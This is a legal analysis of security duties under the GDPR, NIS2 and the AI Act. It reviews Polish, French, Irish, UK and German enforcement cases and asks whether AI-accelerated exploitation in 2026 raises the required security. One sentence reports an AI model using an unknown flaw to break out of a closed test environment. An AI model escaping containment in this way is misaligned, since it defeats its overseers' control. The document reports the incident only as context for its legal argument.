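For high-risk AI systems, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk, the risk left after all the measures, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgment first, and an authority can review it. Neither Article 9 nor the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 mentions cost.

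Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino (2023) examined the draft of this rule in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. The Commission had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible", with regard to the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable if read narrowly, because a provider can almost always do a little more and the wording sets no stopping point. They preferred amendments from the European Parliament that introduced reasonableness, and with it a comparison of costs and benefits like the one courts make in negligence cases. They also wanted regulators and affected people to have a say in what counts as acceptable, since the answer depends on values as well as engineering.

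The final text is a compromise. It still sets a strict duty to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". But the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or development, or through technical information for its users. Reasonableness therefore partly determines which risks the provider must address, but the article does not apply the word to the judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

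Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool could stop a known way of manipulating its rankings for €400,000 a year. Article 32 of the GDPR lists implementation costs as a factor, so a controller can argue under it that a measure's cost is out of proportion to the risk. The toolmaker has a harder case because Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't mention cost. It can argue that mitigation at that price is not reasonable, or that the "relevant circumstances" in Article 15 include cost, and a court may well accept one of these arguments because EU law generally requires burdens to be proportionate. But the maker would still have to show that the risk to job applicants is acceptable without the fix, which it can't do by pointing to the money it would save.

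## How regulators and courts have judged compliance

Poland's data protection authority, UODO, has fined the online retailer Morele.net twice for the same breach. Before the second fine, the country's Supreme Administrative Court annulled the first because UODO had not shown that it knew enough to judge the company's security. Article 32 of the GDPR doesn't say how an authority proves which measures a company should have had, and much of the dispute, which began in 2018, is about that question.

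### The breach at Morele.net

In 2018 attackers copied the data of about 2.2 million customers, mostly names, phone numbers, email addresses and delivery addresses. They also copied data from the applications of about 35,000 people who had asked to pay in instalments, according to the EDPB's *Polish DPA imposes €645,000 fine for insufficient organisational and technical safeguards* (2019), which reproduces a UODO press release. These applications gave the applicants' national identity numbers, income, marital status and maintenance payments.

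Morele.net did not notice the theft on its own. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, customers reported text messages that seemed to come from the shop and linked to a fake payment page. The attackers also demanded a ransom. Morele.net refused to pay, and the data went on sale online.

On 10 September 2019 UODO fined the company PLN 2,830,410 (about €645,000), its highest fine until then. The most important failures were that employees could log in to the customer data panel with a single authentication factor, and that nobody reacted to four months of unusual network traffic. UODO counted the company's repairs, cooperation and clean record in its favour.

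UODO used published documents to decide what the state of the art had been. It treated ISO standards as a reliable benchmark, including those without a Polish translation, and also drew on advice from ENISA, NIST and OWASP. CMS's *High fine imposed by the Polish Data Protection Authority for an infringement* names several of the texts, including ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's login guidelines and OWASP's 2017 list of the ten main risks to web applications. All of them were available before the attack.

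The ISO standard established only that access control matters. The recommendation to use a second authentication factor came from OWASP and from an ENISA guide to data security for small and medium-sized businesses. The retailer had 2.2 million customers, so it could hardly argue that a measure recommended for smaller businesses was excessive.

UODO credited Morele.net with checking its protections against known vulnerabilities, but found that the company never assessed whether its measures as a whole fitted the risk. UODO concluded that a proper assessment would have revealed both the weak login and the unusual traffic.

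These documents are good evidence of what experts recommended in 2018 but poor evidence of what other large online shops were doing, and Morele.net based its defence on that gap.

### The dispute over UODO's expertise

The company lost its first appeal, at the Voivodeship Administrative Court in Warsaw. UODO's *Court dismissed an appeal against the decision of the President* (2020) reports that the court agreed with the regulator on both the login and the monitoring.

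The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed and annulled the fine on 9 February 2023. Morele.net had asked UODO to appoint an expert to establish what security was standard among online retailers of similar size and whether the company had met that standard. UODO had refused and relied on its own staff, but the judges doubted that the staff had the specialist knowledge to assess such a large business.

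UODO's president at the time, Nowak (2023), protested in a letter to the president of the court. The letter quotes the judges as reasoning that the staff had gained their experience under the old law, which contained nothing like Article 32. Nowak answered that, by this logic, nobody in Poland could have been an expert in 2019, because everyone's experience predated the GDPR. This is a good objection because a login system works the same way whichever statute applies.

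His other main argument, that the judgment threatened the authority's independence under EU law, is weaker, because an authority that hears an expert can still disagree with that expert. The CJEU's later ruling on expert reports, in the Bulgarian tax agency case, doesn't settle the Polish question, because it concerned claims for compensation.

It is unclear what the Polish court required of UODO. UODO's *The President of the Personal Data Protection Office again fined Morele.net company* (2024) says that UODO should have either appointed an expert or written down its own analysis of the company's security, so that the company could respond to it. But one passage in Nowak's letter says plainly that UODO should have granted the request for an expert.

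UODO chose the written analysis. Morele.net accused the employees who wrote it of bias and demanded their removal from the case. UODO replied that the same accusation would disqualify all its employees. UODO could have avoided that problem by appointing an outsider.

The analysis repeated the findings on the login and the monitoring. It also found that Morele.net had left some data unencrypted, which the company admitted, and had never assessed the risk of letting people log in from a public network. After the attack, the company was not sure what the attackers had taken. On 17 January 2024 UODO fined it PLN 3,819,960, about 35% more than its first fine. UODO calculated the amount using the EDPB's 2023 guidelines on fines for the first time.

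The Voivodeship Administrative Court upheld the second fine on 16 September 2024. According to UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the complaint Morele.net against the decision* (2024), the judges found that UODO's staff were competent to assess security measures and that it had given sufficient reasons for not using an expert. The company's *Morele.net Comments on UODO Communication* records that the judges also rejected the argument that a second fine could not exceed the first. Morele.net announced another appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court, and no judgment on it appears to have been published.

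In *Morele.net's Statement Regarding the UODO Communication*, the company maintains that its measures were consistent with market practice at the time. If true, this is evidence that they met the lowest of the three German levels. But if the GDPR requires the middle one, a shop could have matched its competitors in 2018 and still fallen short, because more secure login systems were on sale and experts were recommending them. The question Morele.net wanted the expert to answer was based on the lowest level.

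### Fortum and the missing firewall

In *III OSK 445/23*, decided on 6 February 2026, the Supreme Administrative Court (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny) was much more willing to trust UODO than it had been in the first Morele.net judgment three years earlier.

Fortum sells electricity and gas, and another company, Pika, ran its digital archive of customer documents. After Fortum complained again in April 2020 that the archive was slow, Pika set up an additional server with search software and filled it with real customer data. The server was open to the internet. Two people independently told Fortum that they could get into its customer database, which somebody had already copied. Fortum eventually counted 120,428 customers in the database, of whom 95,711 needed a warning and the rest were businesses or people who had died.

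UODO fined Fortum PLN 4,911,732 and Pika PLN 250,135. According to UODO's summary in *The controller and the processor are responsible for the processing* (2026), Pika had not tested its security during development, had used real data for testing without replacing names with codes, and had not fully configured its protections, including the firewall. UODO used ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 as benchmarks, citing them for the point that a company should keep real data out of test systems or protect it there as well as in the live system.

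Fortum's contract with Pika required encryption and pseudonymisation, but Fortum had never checked whether Pika complied. Fortum explained that the two companies had worked together for years without an incident and that Pika was a market leader. UODO did not accept a supplier's reputation as a substitute for checking.

In October 2022 the Voivodeship Administrative Court annulled both fines. Fortum and Pika disagreed about some of the facts, such as whether Fortum had approved the change beforehand, and the judges thought that UODO had reported both versions without deciding which was correct. They also wanted UODO to make findings on technical standards and market practice. The Supreme Administrative Court soon asked for similar findings in the Morele.net case.

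This time the Supreme Administrative Court sided with UODO. It held that UODO had established all the relevant facts and explained its decision coherently, and it told the lower court to treat those findings as complete. But the fines are not final, because the lower court must decide the case again.

The two judgments may differ because one failure was more basic than the other. An expert on the e-commerce sector is hardly needed to establish that a database of identity numbers requires a firewall, but whether a retailer's staff needed a second login factor in 2018 was more open to argument. The court may also have gained confidence in UODO, which had several more years of experience with GDPR cases by 2026.

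A third case gives some support to the second explanation. After someone obtained the data of more than 114,000 prepaid customers of Virgin Mobile, UODO found that the company had not regularly tested its security. UODO's *The controller should regularly assess and test the security measures in place* (2026) reports that the Supreme Administrative Court upheld the fine on 7 May 2026. The court agreed that the infringement lasted from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR started to apply, until the company obtained a certificate in July 2020, which left no grace period for learning what the new law required.

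Virgin Mobile's fine had also gone back to UODO for a second decision. UODO reduced it from PLN 1,968,524 to PLN 1,599,395 because it used a more recent year's accounts. Challenging a fine can therefore raise or lower it, even when the findings stay the same.

### Decisions in France, Ireland and the UK

Regulators elsewhere have found similar gaps. The UK cases below apply the UK's version of the GDPR, which kept Article 32. Some of the fines also cover other infringements, such as unlawful marketing by EDF and late notification by Meta.

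| Organisation | Regulator and date | What was missing | Benchmark | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | CNIL, November 2022 | Strong, salted password hashing | CNIL's position that MD5 had been outdated since 2004 | €600,000 |
| Meta | Irish Data Protection Commission, September 2024 | Any protection for some stored passwords | Wide agreement that nobody should store passwords in readable form | €91 million |
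| Advanced | UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), March 2025 | Multifactor authentication on all accounts, vulnerability scans, prompt patching | Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | £3.07 million |
| Capita | ICO, October 2025 | Separate administrator accounts, quick response to alerts | Capita's own one-hour target, and earlier warnings | £14 million |
| Free and Free Mobile | CNIL, January 2026 | Robust login for remote access, effective detection of intruders | Measures that the CNIL called elementary | €42 million |

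EDF, the French electricity company, used MD5 to hash the passwords of more than 25,000 accounts on one of its sites until July 2022. It also stored over two million other passwords without a salt.

Advanced, which supplies software to the British health service, had introduced multifactor authentication on many of its systems. In August 2022 attackers got in through a customer's account that lacked it and took the data of 79,404 people. For 890 of them, who received care at home, the data included instructions for getting into their homes.

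The Capita decision is unusual because the most damaging benchmark was the company's own target. Capita runs pension schemes and other services for large organisations. Its software raised an alarm within ten minutes of the intrusion in March 2023. Capita's target was to respond within an hour, but it took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer, and the attackers stole the data of 6.6 million people. An organisation that misses its own target has little room to argue that the expectation was unreasonable or unknown. Earlier tests had also shown Capita at least three times that intruders could move too easily between its systems.

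Small organisations get fined for simpler mistakes. The president of a Polish district court was fined after someone lost an unencrypted memory stick with the data of 400 people under probation supervision. Digital Policy Alert's *Poland* records that the Supreme Administrative Court upheld the penalty in September 2024. The news site Poland Insight reports that a Warsaw university was fined PLN 50,000 after an employee copied applicants' data to a private computer that was later stolen.

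### What the EDPB's collection of cases adds

The EDPB's *One-Stop-Shop case digest on Security of Processing and Data Breach Notification* (2023) covers a broader group of decisions than the handful of well-known fines, which could be misleading on their own. According to Harneys' *Insights from EDPB's One-Stop-Shop case digest on Security of Processing* (2024), the digest is based on 90 decisions from January 2019 to June 2023. The one-stop-shop is the procedure by which one national authority leads a case that affects people in several EU countries. Kosta, a law professor, wrote the digest as an outside expert, so it does not necessarily represent the EDPB's position.

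Most of these cases began with an attack by outsiders. *Data Protection Rulings by European Regulators Offer Insights Into Their Security Expectations*, by Werry, Ridgway and colleagues, identifies the measures that the authorities expected: encryption of data in transit and in storage, records of who had used which server, individual accounts with multifactor authentication, and staff training. The authorities objected to plain HTTP, to the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, and to passwords that were weak or sent unencrypted. For password storage they approved of bcrypt, scrypt and Argon2, all deliberately slow to compute. The oldest of the three, bcrypt, dates from 1999.

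The digest excludes purely national cases, such as Morele.net, and Kosta concentrated on the decisions that seemed most significant, so it is not a guide to how often each failing occurs. The decisions still show that authorities in different countries expect much the same things.

### Old measures and the frontier

In nearly all these cases, organisations were punished for lacking basic measures that had existed for years. EDF was still using MD5 eighteen years after the algorithm had, in the CNIL's view, stopped being state of the art. Unix systems were hashing passwords in the 1970s, about four decades before Meta found readable passwords on its servers. Firewalls were common by the mid-1990s.

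The login at Morele.net is harder to judge. Companies had been able to buy devices that generate login codes since the 1980s, but the documents UODO relied on for the second factor dated from about a year before the breach. This probably helps explain why the Supreme Administrative Court asked for better evidence of the standard in this case. A regulator has to prove more when it expects measures that many comparable firms still lack.

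The decisions are strong evidence that missing the basics infringes Article 32 for anyone with sensitive data or many customers. They do not establish that the basics are enough, and they give little indication of how much more the law can demand. Authorities have limited staff and choose cases they can win, and attackers rarely need sophisticated methods when an account has no second factor. An organisation that has all the basic protections and loses data to a very skilled attacker may never become a published case.

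### Emailed invoices in Germany

German courts have come closer to addressing that question in disputes over emailed invoices. In a common fraud, a criminal intercepts an invoice and changes the bank details, so the customer pays the criminal. The courts then have to decide whether the sender should have protected the email better.

Most email has transport encryption, which protects a message while it travels between mail servers but lets the servers read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read the message. Software for this has existed since 1991, but few people use it because both sides have to install it and exchange keys.

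In July 2023 the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe heard a case about a used car that one company had sold to another for €13,500. The buyer had paid a fraudster after receiving a second email with different bank details. The court ordered the buyer to pay the seller as well. No law required specific protections for such emails and the companies had not agreed on any, so the seller only had to take the precautions that businesses could reasonably expect of each other. Those did not include end-to-end encryption. The buyer could not rely on the GDPR because the invoice concerned a company and not a person.

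The Higher Regional Court of Schleswig reached the opposite result in December 2024. A building firm had emailed a private customer an invoice for about €15,000, using transport encryption, and the customer paid a fraudster. The court held that he still owed the money but could claim the same amount from the firm as damages under the GDPR, so on balance he owed nothing. It found transport encryption insufficient given how much the customer could lose, and considered end-to-end encryption the right choice at the time. It said a firm that found this too difficult could send its invoices by post.

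The two courts differed partly because they applied different law. The Karlsruhe court decided a contract dispute between businesses, while the Schleswig court applied Article 32. But an administrative court in Mainz had also applied Article 32, in 2020, and found transport encryption sufficient for a lawyer's ordinary emails to clients, so the courts also disagree about whether transport encryption is enough.

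The Karlsruhe court applied the lowest level of the Kalkar scale, and the Schleswig court applied the middle one. The Schleswig judgment is one of the few that require more than common practice, but the measure it required was more than thirty years old.

The Schleswig ruling is hard to defend on practical grounds. A firm cannot send an end-to-end encrypted email to a customer who has no key, and most private customers have none. Encryption also mainly keeps messages secret, whereas the customer lost his money because somebody had altered one. A digital signature, which reveals changes, or a phone call to confirm the account number would have addressed that more directly. The court was right, though, to consider what the customer stood to lose, because an invoice for €15,000 needs more care than a newsletter sent through the same mail server.

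### Judging with hindsight

Morele.net complained that UODO was assessing its 2018 security more than five years later. Hindsight can distort such an assessment, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in 1975. A regulator who knows that the attacker came in through the staff login will find it hard to imagine a reasonable person leaving that login as it was.

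In the first Morele.net case, the Supreme Administrative Court stressed that safeguards have to be appropriate to the risk, not effective every time, according to the legal directory Chambers. There is some evidence that regulators follow this principle. Poland Insight's *Poland's Data Protection Authority Fines Organizations Nearly PLN 64.5m in 2025* cites a survey by the law firm DLA Piper in which European authorities received 443 breach reports a day, or about 160,000 a year. Only a very small share can have led to fines. Some fines also involved no known attack. Meta found the readable passwords itself, and the CNIL began investigating EDF after customers complained.

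These figures do not rule out an effect of hindsight on the few breach cases that end in a fine. A fair check is whether an inspector visiting the day before the attack would have found the same fault. The finding against Capita passes this check because earlier tests had reported the weakness three times. The finding against Morele.net also passes, because an inspector using the OWASP list would have noticed the single-factor login.

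The finding on Morele.net's monitoring is more doubtful. A growing online shop's traffic can rise for many innocent reasons, and it rises every year before Christmas, so four months of unusual traffic would have been a less obvious warning at the time than in hindsight. UODO's finding would have been easier to defend if it had relied only on the absence of any system for examining unusual traffic, which an inspector could have seen before the breach.

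UODO also noted that Morele.net introduced several protections after the theft, including two-factor authentication, and reasoned that they would have helped if they had been in place earlier. This shows that the company was able to install them, but not that the law had required them, because a company that has just lost 2.2 million customers' data may well decide to do more than the minimum. American federal courts do not let a claimant use improvements made after an incident to prove negligence, partly so that nobody has a reason to delay repairs. The GDPR has no such rule, and regulators routinely examine what an organisation did after a breach. They also give credit for it, as UODO did in 2019, which reduces the risk that companies will delay improvements.

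### Fines under an open standard

People should be able to know what the law forbids before it punishes them, but the phrase "appropriate security" gives them little guidance. *Glosa do wyroku Naczelnego Sądu Administracyjnego w Warszawie z 9 lutego 2023* (2023), an article on the 2023 judgment, warns that without a proper inspection method, UODO cannot answer the charge that its supposedly objective assessments are subjective and that it treats some controllers more strictly than others.

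An American court has accepted the same objection. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory in Atlanta, had installed file-sharing software that exposed the records of 9,300 patients. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v FTC* (2018) a federal appeals court threw out the order because it did not tell the company what to do. A firm that violates such an order faces heavy penalties, and the judges thought no court could fairly decide whether a programme was reasonable enough.

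This case supports critics of open security duties less than it seems to, though they often cite it. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's past conduct had been unlawful, and objected only to the FTC's vague instruction about what the company had to do in future. In *FTC v Wyndham* (2015), another federal appeals court had already rejected a hotel chain's argument that it lacked fair notice of what the law required. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times, and the court remarked that at least after the second time, the company should have known that its security might be inadequate. The FTC responded to the LabMD ruling by writing more specific orders.

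European fines mostly resemble Wyndham in that they concern past conduct and name particular faults, such as the missing second authentication factor at Advanced. An order that merely told a company to "reach the state of the art" would have the same problem as the order in LabMD, because the company could try in good faith to comply and still not know whether it had done enough.

A German judgment suggests a sensible way to handle the cases in between, which is to treat the law's vagueness as making a company's fault less serious without excusing it. The telecoms company 1&1 had given a customer's new phone number to a caller who provided the customer's name and date of birth. Germany's federal data protection commissioner fined the company €9.55 million in 2019 for checking callers so poorly. In November 2020 the Regional Court of Bonn agreed that 1&1 had infringed Article 32 but cut the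 fine to €900,000, partly because there were no binding rules on how call centres should identify callers and nobody had objected to the company's practice for years.

That approach answers much of the objection. A company that stores readable passwords cannot claim that it had no warning, however open the wording of Article 32. A company has a better claim if it followed an accepted practice until a regulator rejected it, and the regulator can recognise this with a lower fine that still shows others what to change. The building firm in Schleswig was in a harder position. It had used the same transport encryption that the court in Mainz had accepted, but the Schleswig court could not reduce the amount for the firm's minor fault because the case concerned damages rather than a fine.

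The written analysis in the Morele.net case also helps with this problem. When a regulator puts its benchmark in writing, the company can dispute it and a court can check it. UODO's second decision is therefore easier to challenge than its first, though it has survived so far.

### NIS2

The first national laws under NIS2 took effect in 2024, but as of early December 2026 no fine for breaching their security duties appears to have become public. The visible enforcement has been against governments. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 member states that they had not fully put the directive into national law.

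Cases are lacking mainly because the national laws came late. Security decisions can also take a long time. In the Morele.net case, even the first fine came ten months or more after the breach. Authorities can also use warnings, binding instructions and audits before imposing fines, and these earlier measures often stay confidential.

NIS2 may also produce fewer fines than its high maximums suggest. Under Article 35, an authority cannot fine an organisation under NIS2 for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined under the GDPR. When a hospital or an energy supplier loses customer data, the GDPR case may therefore come first and leave the NIS2 authority with only its other powers. The first NIS2 fines are more likely to concern attacks that stop a service without exposing personal data, such as the shutdown of a water plant. There are hardly any GDPR decisions for authorities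 to follow in such cases.

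## Whether the duty rises when attacks improve

According to *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026), the email provider mailbox's summary of the annual report from Germany's BSI, companies had almost two months on average in mid-2025 to close a known software flaw before attackers used it. By mid-2026 they had eight days. The wording of Article 32 of the GDPR did not change during that time. A company that installed security updates every two weeks was well ahead of the average attacker in mid-2025 but behind by mid-2026. Whether it also stopped complying depends on how the legal test accounts for better attacks.

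### Faster attacks in 2026

An exploit is a method or program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Writing one used to take a specialist days or weeks. The BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) reports that AI agents now find flaws, write exploits for them and combine several flaws into one attack. The BSI recorded a 48% rise in attacks that exploit flaws, and raised its overall rating from "tense" to "tense to critical".

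Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the program before and after the update to see what the maker changed and work out what was wrong (ENISA, 2026). Anyone who has not installed the update is then easier to attack than before its release.

The published figures on speed differ widely. *Alltagsgeräte im Visier*, a German news agency report, describes the BSI's eight days as the average time until criminals exploit a new flaw. But CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from the team that protects the EU's institutions, cites a Google estimate of minus seven days, which means attacks typically begin a week before a patch exists. ENISA says attackers can be ready within 15 minutes of a flaw's disclosure. The first two figures are averages, presumably over different sets of flaws, while the third describes how fast attackers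 can be. Attackers never use most flaws, and several of ENISA's numbers come from security firms that benefit from alarm. Still, all the figures suggest that attackers can exploit new flaws quickly.

The number of flaws has grown as well. One company told ENISA that it had catalogued about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. Once it used frontier AI tools, it catalogued about 500 a day. Microsoft's July 2026 updates fixed a record 622, according to the German consultancy Secorvo (2026). Secorvo also cites an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which an AI model used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a closed test environment.

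In May 2026, the Swiss NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* still described the scale of autonomous AI attacks as unclear. By November, the BSI was treating AI agents as tools that attackers already used.

### Four routes from a better attack to a stricter duty

A better attack can change what Article 32 requires in four ways, and they take very different amounts of time.

| Effect of the better attack | Words in Article 32 that carry the change | Time it takes |
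|---|---|---|
| Incidents become more likely or more harmful | Security "appropriate to the risk", of "varying likelihood and severity" | Immediate in principle, but organisations notice at their next risk review |
| A measure already in use stops working | Regular testing of the measures' "effectiveness" | From a day to many years |
| Someone sells a better defence | "State of the art" | Months to years |
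| Authorities revise their guidance | None, but guidance is evidence on the other three points | Weeks for a warning, years for a standard |

NIS2 works in much the same way, but it also mentions European and international standards, so the last route has some basis in the directive's text.

The duty can rise by the first route without any new technology. The likelihood of a breach is part of the first stage of the test that the Court of Justice set out in the Bulgarian tax agency case, so a measure that was too expensive for last year's risk may be justified this year if the risk has grown. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission told operators in critical sectors and financial firms to review how they manage risk, because they should expect more frequent AI-powered attacks. A firm that reviews its risks every January would not take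 this change into account until January 2027. Neither the GDPR nor NIS2 sets an interval for reviews, but waiting that long after a public warning is hard to defend.

The second route can be very quick. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that had reached the third round of a NIST competition. Secorvo reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it a day later. MD5 took far longer to disappear because thousands of websites already relied on it, while HAWK was only a candidate. After an attack, a measure can stop counting as state of the art within a day, but replacing it everywhere may take a decade or more.

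On the third route, the AI tools that help attackers also let a software maker search its own code for flaws. *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity officer, concluded in May 2026 that no company could still say it did not know about a flaw in its product. His conclusion would mean that AI scanning already belongs to the state of the art for software makers, but it was too sweeping in May, when developers were still keeping some of the strongest tools from the public. In July, ENISA itself worried that small manufacturers would be unable to afford them. The Commission also says that AI finds flaws faster than it helps repair them, which favours attackers, and it plans a research competition to develop better repair tools.

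The fourth route was unusually fast in 2026. CERT-EU published its warning on 21 April. On 1 May Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. In an advisory on 22 June, quoted in Silicon Saxony's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Cybersecurity* (2026), the BSI said that "previously viable defense assumptions" had come under considerable pressure. ENISA and the Commission published their documents in July.

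None of these texts is binding. eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026) rightly describes the Commission's plan as a policy roadmap, not a new compliance regime. These texts matter legally because they help establish a date by which a careful organisation should have known about the risk.

### What slows the duty down

Cost limits how far the duty rises even when a patch is free, because updates sometimes break things. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Secorvo notes that Microsoft's own updates have repeatedly caused serious problems, which gives administrators good reason to be careful. The German banking association expects many flaws and patches within a short time (Bankenverband 2026).

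Large organisations usually have a committee that approves changes to important systems. ENISA thinks these committees are too slow for attacks that take minutes, and suggests that critical services may have to install patches automatically and accept some outages. It weighs the risk of an outage against the "near-certainty" of an AI-driven breach, but that phrase overstates the danger for most flaws in most companies. Article 32 also counts the availability of systems as part of security, so an untested update that shuts down a hospital's records for a day is itself a security problem.

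The duty also rises more slowly because a defence must exist before anyone can have a duty to use it, and because written standards change slowly. Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government, has used a 14-day limit for security patches since 2014, and *14 Days Is No Longer Enough*, a blog post by the small IT firm BISS Ltd, still describes it as the rule. For high-risk AI systems, there is even less to follow. The Spanish AI authority, AESIA, issued its own non-binding cybersecurity guide because the harmonised standards were not ready.

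Enforcement is slower still. The UK's ICO fined Advanced two years and seven months after the attack. At the same pace, a breach in August 2026 would lead to a fine in March 2029. The delay does not lower the duty, since the regulator would still judge the company by what was appropriate in August 2026. But until the fine, other companies would have no decision to learn from, and many would keep following common practice.

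### Three views of the ratchet

Under a state of the art clause, better attacks might act as a ratchet, raising the legal duty over time without letting it fall back. There are three defensible views on whether they do.

The Commission's position is close to the view that the duty rises automatically. Its plan describes the existing laws, if implemented effectively, as "robust to technological and threat developments", and it asks operators to patch faster but does not propose rewriting their security duties. The words "appropriate to the risk" support this view, as does the purpose of the law. If the required protection stayed the same while attacks improved, patients' records would become less safe every year under a statute meant to protect them.

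*Preparedness can't wait*, a commentary from the think tank European Policy Centre, appears to contradict the Commission by calling existing cybersecurity frameworks "ill-equipped" for such capable AI. But the remedies it proposes are mostly practical, such as stronger patch management. The commentary and the Commission could both be right, because a flexible legal duty helps little if the organisations it covers don't change their practices.

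Another view is that the duty can rise only when defences improve. Article 32 creates a duty of means, and a company that already uses the best proven measures on the market has nothing more to adopt when attackers improve. Fining it would punish it for the attackers' progress. This argument is convincing for such companies, but there are few of them. The BSI found that many organisations adopt even basic measures slowly or not at all. When the risk rises, those organisations can no longer justify failing to use measures already on the market.

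The third view is that the duty follows common custom, regardless of the law's wording. Its best support is that regulators have mostly punished the absence of measures that had existed for decades. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court also criticised the regulator in the first Morele.net case for refusing an expert on what similar retailers did. Even the warnings of 2026 mostly recommend familiar measures. The BSI's advisory lists an inventory of systems, patching, monitoring, backups and multifactor authentication, and the Swiss office recommends "well-established measures". Another advantage of custom is that companies can observe it. Custom also changes slowly. *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen* (2026), a news report of 3 December, shows that the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, was still complaining about poor basic protection in German companies and authorities.

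But courts and regulators do not always accept custom as a defence. The CNIL rejected it in the case of the French health website. An American court had done the same in 1932 in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tug that lost a barge in a storm. Like most tugs, it had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

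The text of Article 32 best supports a combination of the first two views. As risk rises, an organisation must use more of the available protection, but only new defences can raise the limit on what it must use. Custom is a better guide to which organisations will be fined.

### A firm that patches every 14 days

Suppose an online pharmacy has 200,000 customers and installs all outstanding updates every second Monday night. Suppose also that attackers used to need about three weeks to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and now need four hours.

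The table gives the average time the pharmacy is open to attack through one flaw, if patches come out at random moments. The time runs from the first working attack until the pharmacy installs the patch.

| When the attack is ready | Patching every 14 days | Every 3 days | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks after the patch | None | None | None |
| 8 days after | 1.3 days | None | None |
| 4 hours after | 6.8 days | 1.3 days | 8 hours |
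| 7 days before | 14 days | 8.5 days | 7.5 days |

When attacks take three weeks to arrive, a 14-day patching cycle is adequate. When they take four hours, the pharmacy is exposed for almost a week per flaw, and a three-day cycle would remove about 80% of that time. When attacks begin before the patch exists, faster patching still helps, but going from a three-day cycle to a one-day cycle only cuts exposure from 8.5 days to 7.5. Ollie Whitehouse makes a similar point in the Risky Business podcast episode *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, whose notes say that patching faster "will only get organisations so far". He wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and design their systems better.

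Suppose that in September 2026 attackers entered the pharmacy's public web server through a flaw for which the software maker had released a patch nine days earlier, and copied customers' medicine orders.

If the duty rises automatically, the pharmacy has probably infringed Article 32. An attack had become much more likely, the data were sensitive, and the authorities had been warning about the change since April. Even small firms could have heard about it, since Greater Birmingham Chambers (2026), a local business association, wrote on 22 May that what used to take weeks now happened in hours.

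The view that defences must improve first leads to the same result here, because automatic updates have been available for more than 20 years. Faster attacks gave the pharmacy a reason to accept the inconvenience of using them more often. The two views differ only about attacks that arrive before the patch.

The pharmacy's best defence is common custom, because 14 days is a recognised limit for installing critical patches. In 2022 the ICO fined the law firm Tuckers £98,000 after a ransomware attack. Tuckers had taken five months to install a critical patch, and the ICO cited the 14-day limit in Cyber Essentials as a benchmark. The pharmacy could argue that it met the same benchmark.

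That defence is weaker than it looks, because the limit is a general maximum for organisations of every kind, including those with little to lose, and a controller that relies on a standard must still check that its measures work. Expectations had also begun to change. According to Secorvo, Microsoft now advises customers to install regular updates within three days and to finish within five. The advice appeared in a marketing article for Microsoft's own update service, but Secorvo considers it appropriate despite being sceptical of Microsoft's updates.

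One of the July patches shows why. It fixed a flaw in the Windows software that issues digital identities inside a company's network. Microsoft released the patch on 14 July, and details of the flaw became public ten days later. A firm that patched on Monday 13 July and again on Monday 27 July would have stayed vulnerable for three days after that.

A regulator should therefore find that by September the 14-day cycle was too slow for the public web server, but should be more reluctant to find the same for a warehouse computer that outsiders cannot reach. Similarly, the British advice is to patch the devices at the edge of a network first and then work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

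The case against the pharmacy also depends on when the theft happened. If the same theft had happened in early March 2026, before the warnings from CERT-EU and the NCSC, the case would have been considerably weaker, even if the regulator decided it in 2029.

The pharmacy can comply without installing every update on every machine within hours. Secorvo recommends installing updates in stages, starting with test systems and one machine of each redundant pair. If the pharmacy has to delay an urgent patch for its web server, it can take the affected function offline in the meantime and write down why. If attackers are already using the flaw, the law may well require the pharmacy to patch it or take the function offline the same day.

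### When no available defence works

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the vendor has released a fix. Until then, the best available protection is to limit the damage by measures such as separating systems from each other, switching off exposed functions and watching for intruders. ENISA recommends investing in such measures for periods when there is no patch. A hospital that does this well has met its duty even if someone gets in. It would be unreasonable to require the hospital to close whenever an unknown flaw might exist, because that is always possible.

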